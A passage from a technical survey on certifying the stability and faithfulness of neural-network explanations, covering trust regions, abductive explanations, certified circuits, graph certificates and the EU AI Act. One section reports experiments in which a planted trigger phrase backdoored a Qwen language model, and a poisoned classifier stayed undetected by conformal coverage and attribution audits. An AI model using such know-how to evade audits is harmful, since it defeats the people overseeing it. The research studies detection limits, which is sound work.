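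The search on real data covered five representative examples each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, the HELOC credit dataset and a medical dataset on heart arrhythmia. LIME usually had wider trust regions than SHAP, but this doesn't make it the better explainer. In one credit case, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the applicant's own data, where SHAP's is typically 1. In another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own data, and it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

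By reusing explanations, Dhurandhar and colleagues could cover the HELOC dataset with about a tenth as many explanations, using less than 20% of the queries LIME would need to explain every applicant. However, they counted an applicant as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest were within the region. The other features could lie outside it, so the certificate doesn't apply to everyone counted. Fidelity still met the threshold in most of these cases.

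A trust region limits the error of one explanation, but a new explanation for another point inside the region may still look different. For 22 HELOC applicants, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the original explanation with new ones. The top five features overlapped by 85% on average inside the region and 77% outside, and the rank correlations were 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside.

Knowledge of the model can turn part of the search into a proof. Suppose the explanation is linear with coefficients α and agrees with the model at x₀, and the model's output changes by at most L times the distance from x₀. Fidelity then stays above θ at every point within

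(1 − θ) / (‖α‖ + L)

of x₀, without any queries. For g(x) = x², the slope is at most 3 between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a guaranteed distance of 0.05. This is a tenth of the true half-width, but it holds for every point.

### Proving that a set of features is enough

Logic-based methods look for abductive explanations, in which the selected features guarantee the prediction for all allowed values of the others. A solver finds one by elimination:

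1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Let one feature vary and ask the solver whether any combination of allowed values changes the prediction.
3. If none does, leave that feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat this for every other feature.

The features that remain fixed form a minimal explanation.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows the steps. Its output is

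f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which equals 2 at (1, 0.5). Suppose an alarm sounds when the output exceeds 1.5 and each feature may change by up to 0.3. If x₁ can vary, it can fall to 0.7, where the output is 1.1 and the alarm is silent, so x₁ must stay fixed. If x₂ varies instead, every increase in one unit cancels a decrease in the other. The output remains exactly 2, so x₁ alone is an abductive explanation.

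The set of features that remains can depend on the order in which the solver frees them. In the alarm that uses the higher of two readings, 1.00 and 0.99, fixing either sensor alone guarantees an output above 0.9. If the solver frees sensor 1 first, it must keep sensor 2 fixed, and vice versa. A minimal set is therefore not necessarily unique. It may not even be the smallest, because another order may leave fewer features.

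VeriX, a system that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett presented in 2023, applies this procedure to neural networks. It ranks the pixels by how sensitive the prediction is to each one, then tries to free the least sensitive first, which tends to give smaller explanations. Its tests used small images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs.

### What the solver costs

The basic procedure needs one solver query per feature, which means 784 queries for the pixels of an MNIST digit and 50,176 for an ImageNet picture. At one second per query, the digit would take 13 minutes and the picture 14 hours. Grouping the ImageNet pixels into 196 patches would reduce this to one query per patch, but each query would still involve the whole network.

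The queries themselves are the greater obstacle, because the number of cases to check can double with every ReLU unit that can switch on or off, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Wicker and colleagues ruled out exact solvers even for networks much smaller than the classifiers in the MuS and SCA experiments. In 2024, Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote that formal explanations were typically limited to tree-based models or quantized neural networks, whose weights take only a few possible values.

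In 2026, FAME replaced the exact solver with bounds on the output, which makes it possible to handle larger networks. The guarantee remains sound, but the explanation may include more features than necessary. In the two-unit example, with x₁ fixed and x₂ free, interval arithmetic puts the first unit's output between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second's between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower bounds add up to 1.4, which is below the alarm's threshold of 1.5, so the method can't prove that x₂ can vary without changing the result. The explanation therefore includes both features, although x₁ alone is enough.

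The size of the allowed region also determines how an abductive explanation relates to hard stability. VeriX lets unselected pixels vary within a limited distance of their actual values, which usually excludes the zeros that MuS and SCA substitute for missing patches. An explanation can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If the allowed range for every unselected pixel included both zero and its actual value, an abductive explanation would be hard stable for any number of added patches. But a bright pixel would then need almost the full range from black to white, which gives solvers more cases to check and makes bounds much looser.

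## Certifying explanations against changes to the examples or the graph

Pixel values can shift by tiny amounts, but some changes are discrete, such as adding a bond to a molecule or removing a photograph from a set of examples. Gaussian noise has no natural equivalent for these changes. Two recent methods instead run an explainer on many parts of the data, combine the results by vote, and prove how many single changes it would take to overturn the outcome.

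### Finding a circuit from examples

A circuit is the set of components inside a network that carries out one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. The components may be feature channels in an image network or connections between parts of a language model. To find a circuit, researchers collect examples of the behaviour, score every component on them and keep the highest-scoring ones. Swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit considerably, so it may reflect the chosen examples more than the behaviour.

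Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) adapt their pixel-by-pixel method to this problem in *Certified Circuits*. Their procedure deletes each example with probability p_del, runs the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. As with pixels, a component is certified in or out only if that result gets more than a share τ of the votes. The certified circuit contains only the components certified in, so it also leaves out any on which the procedure abstains.

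The certificate covers up to r edits to the example set, where an edit inserts, removes or replaces one example:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p_del, rounded down.

To see why, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining examples are the same as before. Only the other 1 − p_del^r of draws can produce different votes. A component whose share of the votes exceeded τ therefore keeps a share above τ − (1 − p_del^r). This is still a majority if p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ, and taking logarithms gives the formula. Insertions and removals do less damage than replacements.

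For images, Anani and colleagues use p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which makes 1.5 − τ equal to 0.55. One edit passes the test because 0.6 is above 0.55, but two edits fail because 0.6² is 0.36. No threshold τ could certify two edits at this deletion rate, since 1.5 − τ is always above 0.5.

As with the pixel certificates, an allowed edit can turn a certified component into an abstention, contrary to the theorem. Suppose a channel appears in every circuit. Someone then replaces one photograph with another, and the algorithm drops the channel whenever a draw includes the new photograph. If 40% of draws include it, the channel's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but the certifier now abstains, so the certified circuit loses the channel.

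### Smaller circuits with higher scores

The main image experiments used ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 3,840 candidate channels, and 50 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. With so many simultaneous tests, a channel needs about 98% of the 1,000 votes. To score a circuit, Anani and colleagues set all other channels to zero and measured how often the network still recognised images of the circuit's own class. The table gives the best score over all circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

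| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside ImageNet's classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

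Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes channels that respond to misleading cues. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the dropped channels responded to hands and wrists. But the score has no penalty for false alarms. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles, which could explain how removing two thirds of a network's channels raises its accuracy from 7% to 94%. The ImageNet-O result supports this explanation, because ImageNet-O shows objects that belong to no ImageNet class, so none of the circuit's possible answers is correct. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs to find circuits and to test them.

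The gains depend on the scoring rule and the network. When the discovery algorithm ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised the ImageNet score only from 80% to 82%. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 draws did better than a single discovery run but worse than the certified circuit, so averaging explains only part of the improvement on ResNet-101.

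The language tests used GPT-2 small, whose graph has 32,491 candidate connections, and sets of 100 prompts. In the IOI task, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. IOI-Hard uses longer prompts, and in Greater-Than the model gives the next year in a sequence. Ordinary circuits already scored 100% on prompts of the original kind, and certified circuits matched this with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On new prompts with added distractions, certified circuits raised the IOI-Hard score from 85% to 91%, while scores on the other two tasks stayed near 100%. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of τ and p_del for each test, which gave the certified method more chances to score well.

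The certificates cover 8 or 9 edits for IOI, 42 for IOI-Hard, and 50 or 59 for Greater-Than. The three largest require a deletion rate of 0.99. At that rate, a draw from 100 prompts keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of draws keep none. The published algorithm has no rule for empty draws. If discovery returned no connections for them, no connection could reach more than 63% of the votes, and the certified circuit would be empty. The software presumably either returns a default circuit or draws again. A default circuit would account for 37% of the votes without using any prompts, and every certified connection would have to belong to it. Drawing again changes the probabilities used in the formula, and the same argument would then cover 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

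Larger example sets avoid this problem. With 1,000 photographs per class, a deletion rate of 0.99 leaves about ten per draw, and circuits certified for 59 edits still outscored ordinary ones on all five image datasets. The software scores each photograph once and reuses the scores, so 1,000 draws take only 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run.

### Splitting a graph so that each edge counts once

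A graph neural network classifies objects made of nodes and edges, such as molecules, where atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. Its explainer scores the edges and returns the k most important ones. Attackers can alter these explanations too. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), changing two edges replaced half of the edges in one explainer's output while the prediction stayed correct.

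The same team then developed a certified defence, XGNNCert, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, presented at the ICLR conference. It works in four steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the two node numbers, assigns every possible edge to one of T groups.
2. The real edges in each group form a sparse subgraph. XGNNCert pads it with all possible edges from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the real graph contains them.
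3. The network classifies each padded subgraph, and the most common class becomes the prediction.
4. For each subgraph that voted for this class, the explainer gives one vote to every edge in its top 30%. The k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

The padding depends only on the nodes, so an attacker who alters edges can't affect it. Each real edge influences exactly one subgraph. If an attacker adds or deletes M edges, at most M subgraphs change, so the leader loses at most M votes and a rival gains at most M. A lead of more than 2M votes is therefore safe. Apart from tie-breaking, the certificate requires

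n_y − n_b > 2M and n_l − n_h > 2M.

The first condition guarantees that the prediction stays the same; n_y and n_b are the vote counts of the top two classes. The second guarantees that at least λ of the k explanatory edges stay in the explanation; n_l is the vote count of the λ-th strongest explanatory edge, and n_h is that of the (k − λ + 1)-th strongest rival. If fewer than λ explanatory edges stayed, at least k − λ + 1 rivals would have entered the explanation. The rivals include the M non-existent edges with the most votes, because the attacker could add them. Unlike the circuit certificate, this one involves no sampling error.

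The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't delete explanatory edges, on the grounds that someone would easily notice the deletion. It also assumes that the node numbers stay fixed. Renumbering the atoms of a molecule changes the groups and can change the explanation, although explanation accuracy varied little across five random numberings.

### What the graph certificates guarantee

Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert on three sets of 1,000 synthetic graphs, each built around a house, diamond or wheel shape, and on two sets of real molecules. In all five sets, the edges that form the correct explanation are known, such as the six bonds of a benzene ring.

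For the house graphs, the certificate guarantees that at least two edges of the explanation survive when an attacker alters 6.2 edges, averaged over the test graphs. This is a large attack, since these graphs have only about 16 edges. But two edges are only a third of the house shape, and the other four may change. The theorem only compares the explanation with the one before the attack, so it does not show that the two edges are correct, as Li and colleagues describe them. With their default settings, more than a quarter of the edges in those explanations were wrong before any attack.

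Voting lowered prediction accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points with the default settings, but it had a larger effect on explanations. The share of correct edges fell from 55.2% to 46.8% on the benzene molecules and from 53.1% to 37.3% on the other molecules, though only from 74.0% to 72.5% on the house graphs. Without the padding, this share was between 4% and 10%, because the explainer had too few edges to work with.

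When an attacker changed two edges outside the explanation, between 0% and 7% of the explanatory edges changed, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence without a certificate.

The certificate applies to a different model from the one an engineer would normally use. A classifier trained only on whole graphs mislabelled 35% to 65% of the padded subgraphs in one setting, so Li and colleagues also trained theirs on padded subgraphs. In *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to retraining as a defence because the resulting explanations are not of the original model. They also warn that combining several explanations can give contradictory results.

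### The two votes compared

Suppose each method collects 100 votes, and one component of a circuit and one edge of a graph each receive 95. Suppose also that the graph's explanation consists of only that edge, the edge with the next most votes has 65, and the prediction is secure.

Each alteration to the graph can change one vote. After 14 alterations, the edge still has at least 81 votes and its rival at most 79, but a fifteenth could tie them at 80, so the certificate covers 14 alterations.

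In the circuit, with a deletion rate of 0.6, each example takes part in about 40 of the 100 votes. Replacing one example can cut the component's votes from 95 to 55, which is still a majority. Replacing two can affect 64 votes and leave only 31, so the certificate covers only one edit, even if we ignore sampling error.

The difference comes mainly from how much data each vote uses, not from random deletion itself. Suppose 50 photographs are split into five separate groups of ten. A component that gets all five votes would keep a majority after any two photographs changed. Random deletion at a rate of 0.8 also leaves ten photographs per draw on average, and with τ = 0.95 it certifies the same two edits. Smaller subsets give larger certificates but less reliable explanations. XGNNCert can use very small groups because the padding supplies edges that the attacker can't change.

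### When someone retrains the model

Both certificates keep the network's weights fixed while the examples or the edges change. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits overlapped by 97% on average across 40 random seeds, but those seeds only controlled which examples the procedure deleted. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers models trained on altered graphs, but it certifies predictions, not explanations. Bounds for small weight changes or for models with similar outputs apply to a retrained network only if it stays within those limits.

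Attributions can differ greatly between retrained copies of a network. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) trained four copies each of six networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, changing only the random seed between copies. Afifi then compared each pair of copies on their gradient attributions for the next step of a route. The copies agreed on the most important location only 50% to 52% of the time. They agreed more often on which type of constraint mattered most, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times (63% to 99% of the time, depending on the network). Some of the disagreement may arise because the copies chose different next stops, which would call for different explanations.

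Randomness in the explainer adds to this variation. Li and colleagues left GNNExplainer, a popular graph explainer, out of their main tests because 37% to 77% of its explanatory edges differed between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated SHAP runs can disagree substantially even when the model's prediction is confident. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) changed one seed at a time to separate the two sources of variation. Five equally accurate models of students' course performance gave widely different feature scores, while changing only the explainer's seed made much less difference.

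The amount of variation depends on the data. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compared the attention weights of eight models trained from different seeds. The weights were surprisingly stable on a set of film reviews, but close to arbitrary for one class in a set of medical records about diabetes.

Such differences don't prove that the copies work differently inside. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats low agreement between attributions as evidence that models reach the same decision from different features, but not as proof that their causal mechanisms differ.

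Coarser summaries may survive retraining better than exact rankings, as the constraint types did in Afifi's tests. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates the regions' importance rankings between models. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable across training seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes building models around a fixed library of concepts, so that attributions for every retrained copy refer to the same concepts. The copies still have different parameters, so they can give the same concept different scores.

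## What a stability certificate does not show

An explainer that returns the same map for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, and the pixel-by-pixel method of Anani and colleagues would certify its whole map. Retraining the network wouldn't change the map either. Yeh and colleagues point out that this explainer is the best possible if low sensitivity is the only goal, and they call it vacuous. Anyone who relies on a stability certificate therefore also needs evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses.

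### How researchers test faithfulness

According to the survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), some definitions of faithfulness penalise missing a feature that matters, some penalise highlighting one that doesn't, and some penalise both. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a paper on graph networks, uses a definition that penalises both. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else changes, and necessary if altering the explanation changes the prediction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so it is zero if either is zero.

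These two requirements can conflict. In the two-sensor alarm, with readings of 1.00 and 0.99, sensor 1 is sufficient because the alarm sounds whatever sensor 2 reads. It isn't necessary, because sensor 2 would still set off the alarm without it. The attribution (1, 0) therefore scores zero, even though it is the correct gradient.

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues compares predicted and actual changes in the output:

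infidelity = E[ (I·A(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where I is a random change to the input. The result depends on how the tester chooses I. For a tiny drift in one of the alarm's readings, the gradient predicts the output exactly, and its infidelity is zero. Suppose instead that I sets one randomly chosen reading to zero. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.00 when sensor 1 fails, but the output falls by only 0.01. The gradient's infidelity is then 0.49, while a constant explainer that always returns (0.5, 0.5) does better, with 0.24. Yeh and colleagues prove that gradients, occlusion scores and Shapley values each minimise infidelity for some choice of I, after rescaling by the input where necessary.

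Deletion tests blank out high-scoring pixels. Removing scattered pixels may destroy little information, because the surrounding pixels reveal what was there, so Yeh and colleagues remove squares instead. A blanked image is also unlike the training data, so the network may fail just because the image is strange. This probably happened with the final-layer gradient maps, which certified well but localised no better than chance.

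The ROAR benchmark addresses this problem by removing the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining the network, but it then tests a different network from the one the attribution explained. Elangovan and Ting (2026) recount in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that many popular explainers did no better than random on ROAR.

A fidelity score can fall even when the model clearly improves. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that steer a network's attributions toward the relevant object. In one experiment, where the background was a strong clue to the class, this training improved accuracy on a randomised test set and increased the network's preference for the foreground, but a fidelity score based on replacing parts of the image with mean values fell for all six explainers. We can't tell from the score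 alone whether the explainers or the fidelity test were at fault.

Model-randomisation tests, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the attribution. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. Elangovan and Ting cite guided backpropagation as a method that behaves like an edge detector regardless of the weights. Its maps trace the outlines of objects, so they look far more convincing than a constant map.

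Passing the randomisation test proves little. An explainer could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and use the output as its map. It would pass the test because the map would change completely with every new set of weights, and it would earn a perfect stability certificate because the map would be the same for every input. It would probably fail a deletion test.

### When an attribution should change

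A faithful attribution sometimes has to be unstable. When the alarm's two sensor readings drift from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, the output starts to depend on the other sensor. An explainer that kept returning (1, 0) would be stable but wrong about which sensor the output depends on.

If the correct attributions at two inputs differ by D, and a certificate limits the explainer's change between them to B, then by the triangle inequality the explainer's errors at the two inputs must add up to at least D − B. The alarm's gradients differ by 1.41. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 changes by only 0.08, so its errors as an estimate of the gradient must add up to at least 1.33. They equal this minimum, with an error of 0.67 at each input.

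Agarwal and colleagues address this objection with relative stability measures, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model. But it is hard to decide which change in the model to measure. The alarm's output is 1.00 before and after the drift, so a measure based on the output would rate the gradient as extremely unstable. A measure based on an internal layer depends on which layer the engineer chooses. A layer that holds the two readings changes by about 1%, while a layer that holds the difference between them changes sign. Checking the attribution against the model's behaviour at each input avoids this choice, but it tests faithfulness rather than stability.

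### What smoothing costs

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model provides robust explanations on its own. For other models, they prove that adding a kernel, which averages over nearby inputs, makes explanations strictly more robust. But an explainer may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explainers and four networks.

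Whether a robust model automatically gives robust explanations depends on what "robust" means. If it means that the output changes slowly as the input changes, the bound of Lin and colleagues guarantees stable Shapley values. Stable gradients require more than that. Levine and colleagues found that training against attacks on predictions did little to protect gradient maps.

The alarm with readings of 1.00 and 0.80 illustrates the drawback of smoothing. The last column uses the bound 0.80·G/σ with G = 1.

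| Noise σ | SmoothGrad attribution | Distance from the gradient (1, 0) | Guaranteed limit on the change from a drift of 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.08) | 0.11 | 0.113 |
| 0.2 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.34 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | (0.61, 0.39) | 0.55 | 0.023 |

Using five times as much noise makes the guarantee five times tighter but increases the distance from the gradient by the same factor. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a similar trade-off on image datasets, although they studied stability to the randomness of training. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, describes SmoothGrad as explaining a surrogate for the model that lacks its fine detail.

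Yeh and colleagues' finding that careful smoothing usually helps both stability and fidelity concerns fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, so it need not contradict these results. If the perturbation I in the infidelity formula is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Stein's lemma implies that SmoothGrad with the same σ has the lowest possible infidelity. SmoothGrad then best summarises how the output responds to changes of that size, while the plain gradient best summarises how it responds to tiny changes.

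*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some explainers but greatly raised scores on the paper's own measure of "robust faithfulness".

A user could therefore match the noise to the changes that matter in practice, but the certificate would still cover only much smaller ones.

### Scores that fit opposite models

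Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, ask whether a user can infer a model's behaviour from its attribution. Their theorem covers explainers with two properties:

- A complete explainer's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline.
- A linear explainer treats features separately when the model does. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every score depends only on that feature's function.

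Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

For a model with one feature and a baseline of zero, completeness fixes the feature's attribution at f(x) − f(0). Let model A be f(x) = x. Let model B rise from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, and then fall with a slope of −1. Both models output 1 at x = 1, so both attributions are 1. But raising x slightly from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

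In the theorem, the user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows near x. The user's decision rule has a worst-case success rate for each behaviour. If the attribution is complete and linear, no rule can make these two rates add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

The proof requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and an all-black image usually meets this condition. It also requires a class of models rich enough to continue either behaviour in many ways. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't.

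The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but it doesn't determine how often attributions mislead users of trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That inference isn't valid in general, because a feature can have a score of zero even when a small change in it strongly affects the model's output.

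A stability certificate limits how much a score can change, but it doesn't show whether the score rises or falls. If x rises from 1.00 to 1.05, model A's score might rise from 1.00 to 1.05 while model B's falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The same certificate fits both models because both scores change by 0.05, but the user needs to know the direction of the change.

Completeness does allow a weaker conclusion. The scores add up to the output minus a constant, so a certificate that the attribution can't move by more than B also guarantees that the model's output can't change by more than √d·B. To find the direction of the change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Two queries are enough for models A and B.

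### What stability adds to a gradient

The plain gradient isn't complete, and for tiny changes it reliably gives the direction. A stability certificate can extend this beyond tiny changes. Suppose the gradient can't move by more than B anywhere within a certain distance of x. For every change δ up to that distance,

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ B‖δ‖,

because the gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ never differs from the gradient at x by more than B. In the two-unit network, the interval method showed that the first score stays between 2 and 3 for changes of up to 0.3. Raising x₁ therefore raises the output throughout that box.

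This supports part of a broader claim in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. The certificate works here because the gradient is already faithful at x. Proving that a constant map is stable adds nothing, because the map is not faithful at x to begin with.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, apply similar reasoning to the decision boundary. A network's gradient at x may be perpendicular to the extension of a boundary that doesn't reach the area around x. But if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point x′ by at most λ‖x − x′‖. The gradient at x′ is perpendicular to the boundary if f is the difference between the two classes' scores. The bound requires the stability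 guarantee to extend as far as x′.

For readings of 1.00 and 0.80, the alarm's gradient is (1, 0), certified up to a distance of 0.14. The nearest input that silences the alarm is (0.90, 0.80), at a distance of 0.10. This is within the certified distance, so the certificate proves that lowering sensor 1 is the quickest way to silence the alarm. For readings of 1.00 and 0.95, the gradient is also (1, 0), but it is certified only up to 0.035. The nearest input that silences the alarm is (0.90, 0.90), at a distance of 0.11, and lowering sensor 1 alone would never silence the alarm.

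On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each gradient and the gradient at the closest boundary point their attacks could find. The distance was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three networks trained to resist attacks. These distances aren't scaled by gradient length, so part of the difference may come from shorter gradients in the three attack-resistant networks.

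### Rankings that change with the explainer

Elangovan and Ting argued at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026 that stability is a property of a model and an explainer together. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared the attributions at epoch 8, when only the final layer had been trained, with those at epoch 19, after the whole network had been fine-tuned. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

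For each image, they compared the highlighted regions at the two stages by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. A value of 1 means the regions are identical. Both explainers are related to Grad-CAM.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap the top two places when the explainer changes, and ResNet50V2 comes last with both explainers. This is the smallest possible change in a ranking of three, although Elangovan and Ting call it a complete reversal.

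The swap also depends on how the classes are weighted in the average. Tuberculosis accounts for 4% of the test images but 53% of the weight. Without that class, DenseNet201 would lead with both explainers. In a separate significance test, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is only 0.019, which is negligible on the paper's own scale. Pneumonia is the only class in which the leader differs between the two explainers.

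The effect on the values themselves is clearer. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. The alarm example alone is enough to show that stability depends on the attribution method as well as the model, because a drift that reverses the alarm's gradient barely changes its Shapley values.

Three networks are too few to support Elangovan and Ting's suggestion that dense connections make explanations stable across explainers. They report no repeated training runs, so the differences between the networks could reflect these particular trained copies rather than their architectures. Their significance tests cover variation between images, not between training runs. The experiment measures how explanations change during training, so it doesn't show how the networks would rank if the inputs changed instead.

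### Two models that agree on every test case

Even a faithful and stable attribution for every test case can miss behaviour that the test cases never trigger. Suppose the alarm has a third input v, a service switch that reads 0 in every test record. One model ignores the switch and the other subtracts it:

f = max(x₁, x₂) and f′ = max(x₁, x₂) − v.

The two models give identical outputs on all the test data, but when the switch reads 1 and the sensors read 1.00 and 0.80, the first model sounds the alarm and the second does not.

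The separation theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues generalises this construction. For any gap in explanation fidelity below 1 and any loss of accuracy below one half, there are two models that match on every measure computed from the certification data, including accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, but differ by at least those amounts in explanation fidelity and later accuracy. In their synthetic test, the second model gave a weight of 8 to an input that was always zero in the certification data. The two models matched on all the prediction measures, but the second model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once that input became active.

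With readings of 1.00 and 0.80, the gradients of the two alarm models are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which distinguishes the models. A stability certificate doesn't distinguish them, because the score for v is constant in both and the certified radius is the same. The reviewer has to look at the score and know that it should be zero.

Other explainers can miss the difference. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives v a score of zero in both models, because the switch doesn't differ from its baseline. Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar limit when they planted a trigger phrase in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a fifth of one class's training examples contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Neither conformal coverage nor an integrated-gradients audit on clean text revealed the attack.

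A small change to the model hides the switch from gradients too. If the second model subtracts 2·ReLU(v − 0.5) instead of v, its outputs and gradients both match those of the first model on every test record. A worst-case certificate would help here if its perturbation set included values of v above 0.5, because the certificate would then have to account for the change in the gradient.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights, gradients or activations. For closed models behind a vendor's interface, they recommend vendor audits, weight escrow or similar arrangements. But their proof covers only a narrower case, in which the tester sees just a sample of ordinary inputs with their labels and outputs. A tester who can choose the inputs can tell the alarm models apart with one query, setting v = 1. If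 the interface returns numerical outputs, the tester can also estimate the gradient by changing each input variable slightly in turn, without access to the weights.

The theorem therefore limits what someone can learn by observing ordinary cases. It applies to a black-box tester only if the tester can't set the silent input, as might happen if a sealed sensor controlled it.

Queries can still fail for practical reasons. If the harmful behaviour required 40 switches to be in one particular pattern, there would be about 1.1 trillion patterns, and trying them all would take 35 years at 1,000 queries per second. Reading the weights might be faster, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

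Access to the model's structure also doesn't guarantee that an audit will detect a compromised model. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the training data of their Telegram classifier. The attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while coverage stayed on target and accuracy on matching validation data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The attribution profile's distance from its reference, S, rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below their limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed.

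## What rules for safety-critical AI ask of explanations

In the examples so far, an engineer or auditor chose to certify an explanation, but a law could also require it. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be interpretable and robust. Its articles on these subjects don't set a numerical standard for how stable an explanation must be, and it isn't clear that the robustness requirement applies to explanations.

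The Act divides its duties between the provider, who puts a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If a company sells an X-ray classifier to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### Helping people interpret the output

Article 13 governs what the provider must tell the deployer. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording suggests that a provider doesn't have to build in an explainer but must describe any it supplies. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the ways to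 meet these duties.

The instructions must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Researchers have published attacks on attributions since 2017, so a provider whose heat maps guide doctors would struggle to argue that a misleading map was unforeseeable. But this duty only requires the provider to warn users of the risk and does not require the maps to be stable.

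The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Stability information can help with this even when the attribution is unstable. If the two-sensor alarm sounds at readings of 1.00 and 0.99, an operator who sees a certified radius of 0.007 next to the attribution (1, 0) would know that a tiny drift in the readings could reverse the attribution.

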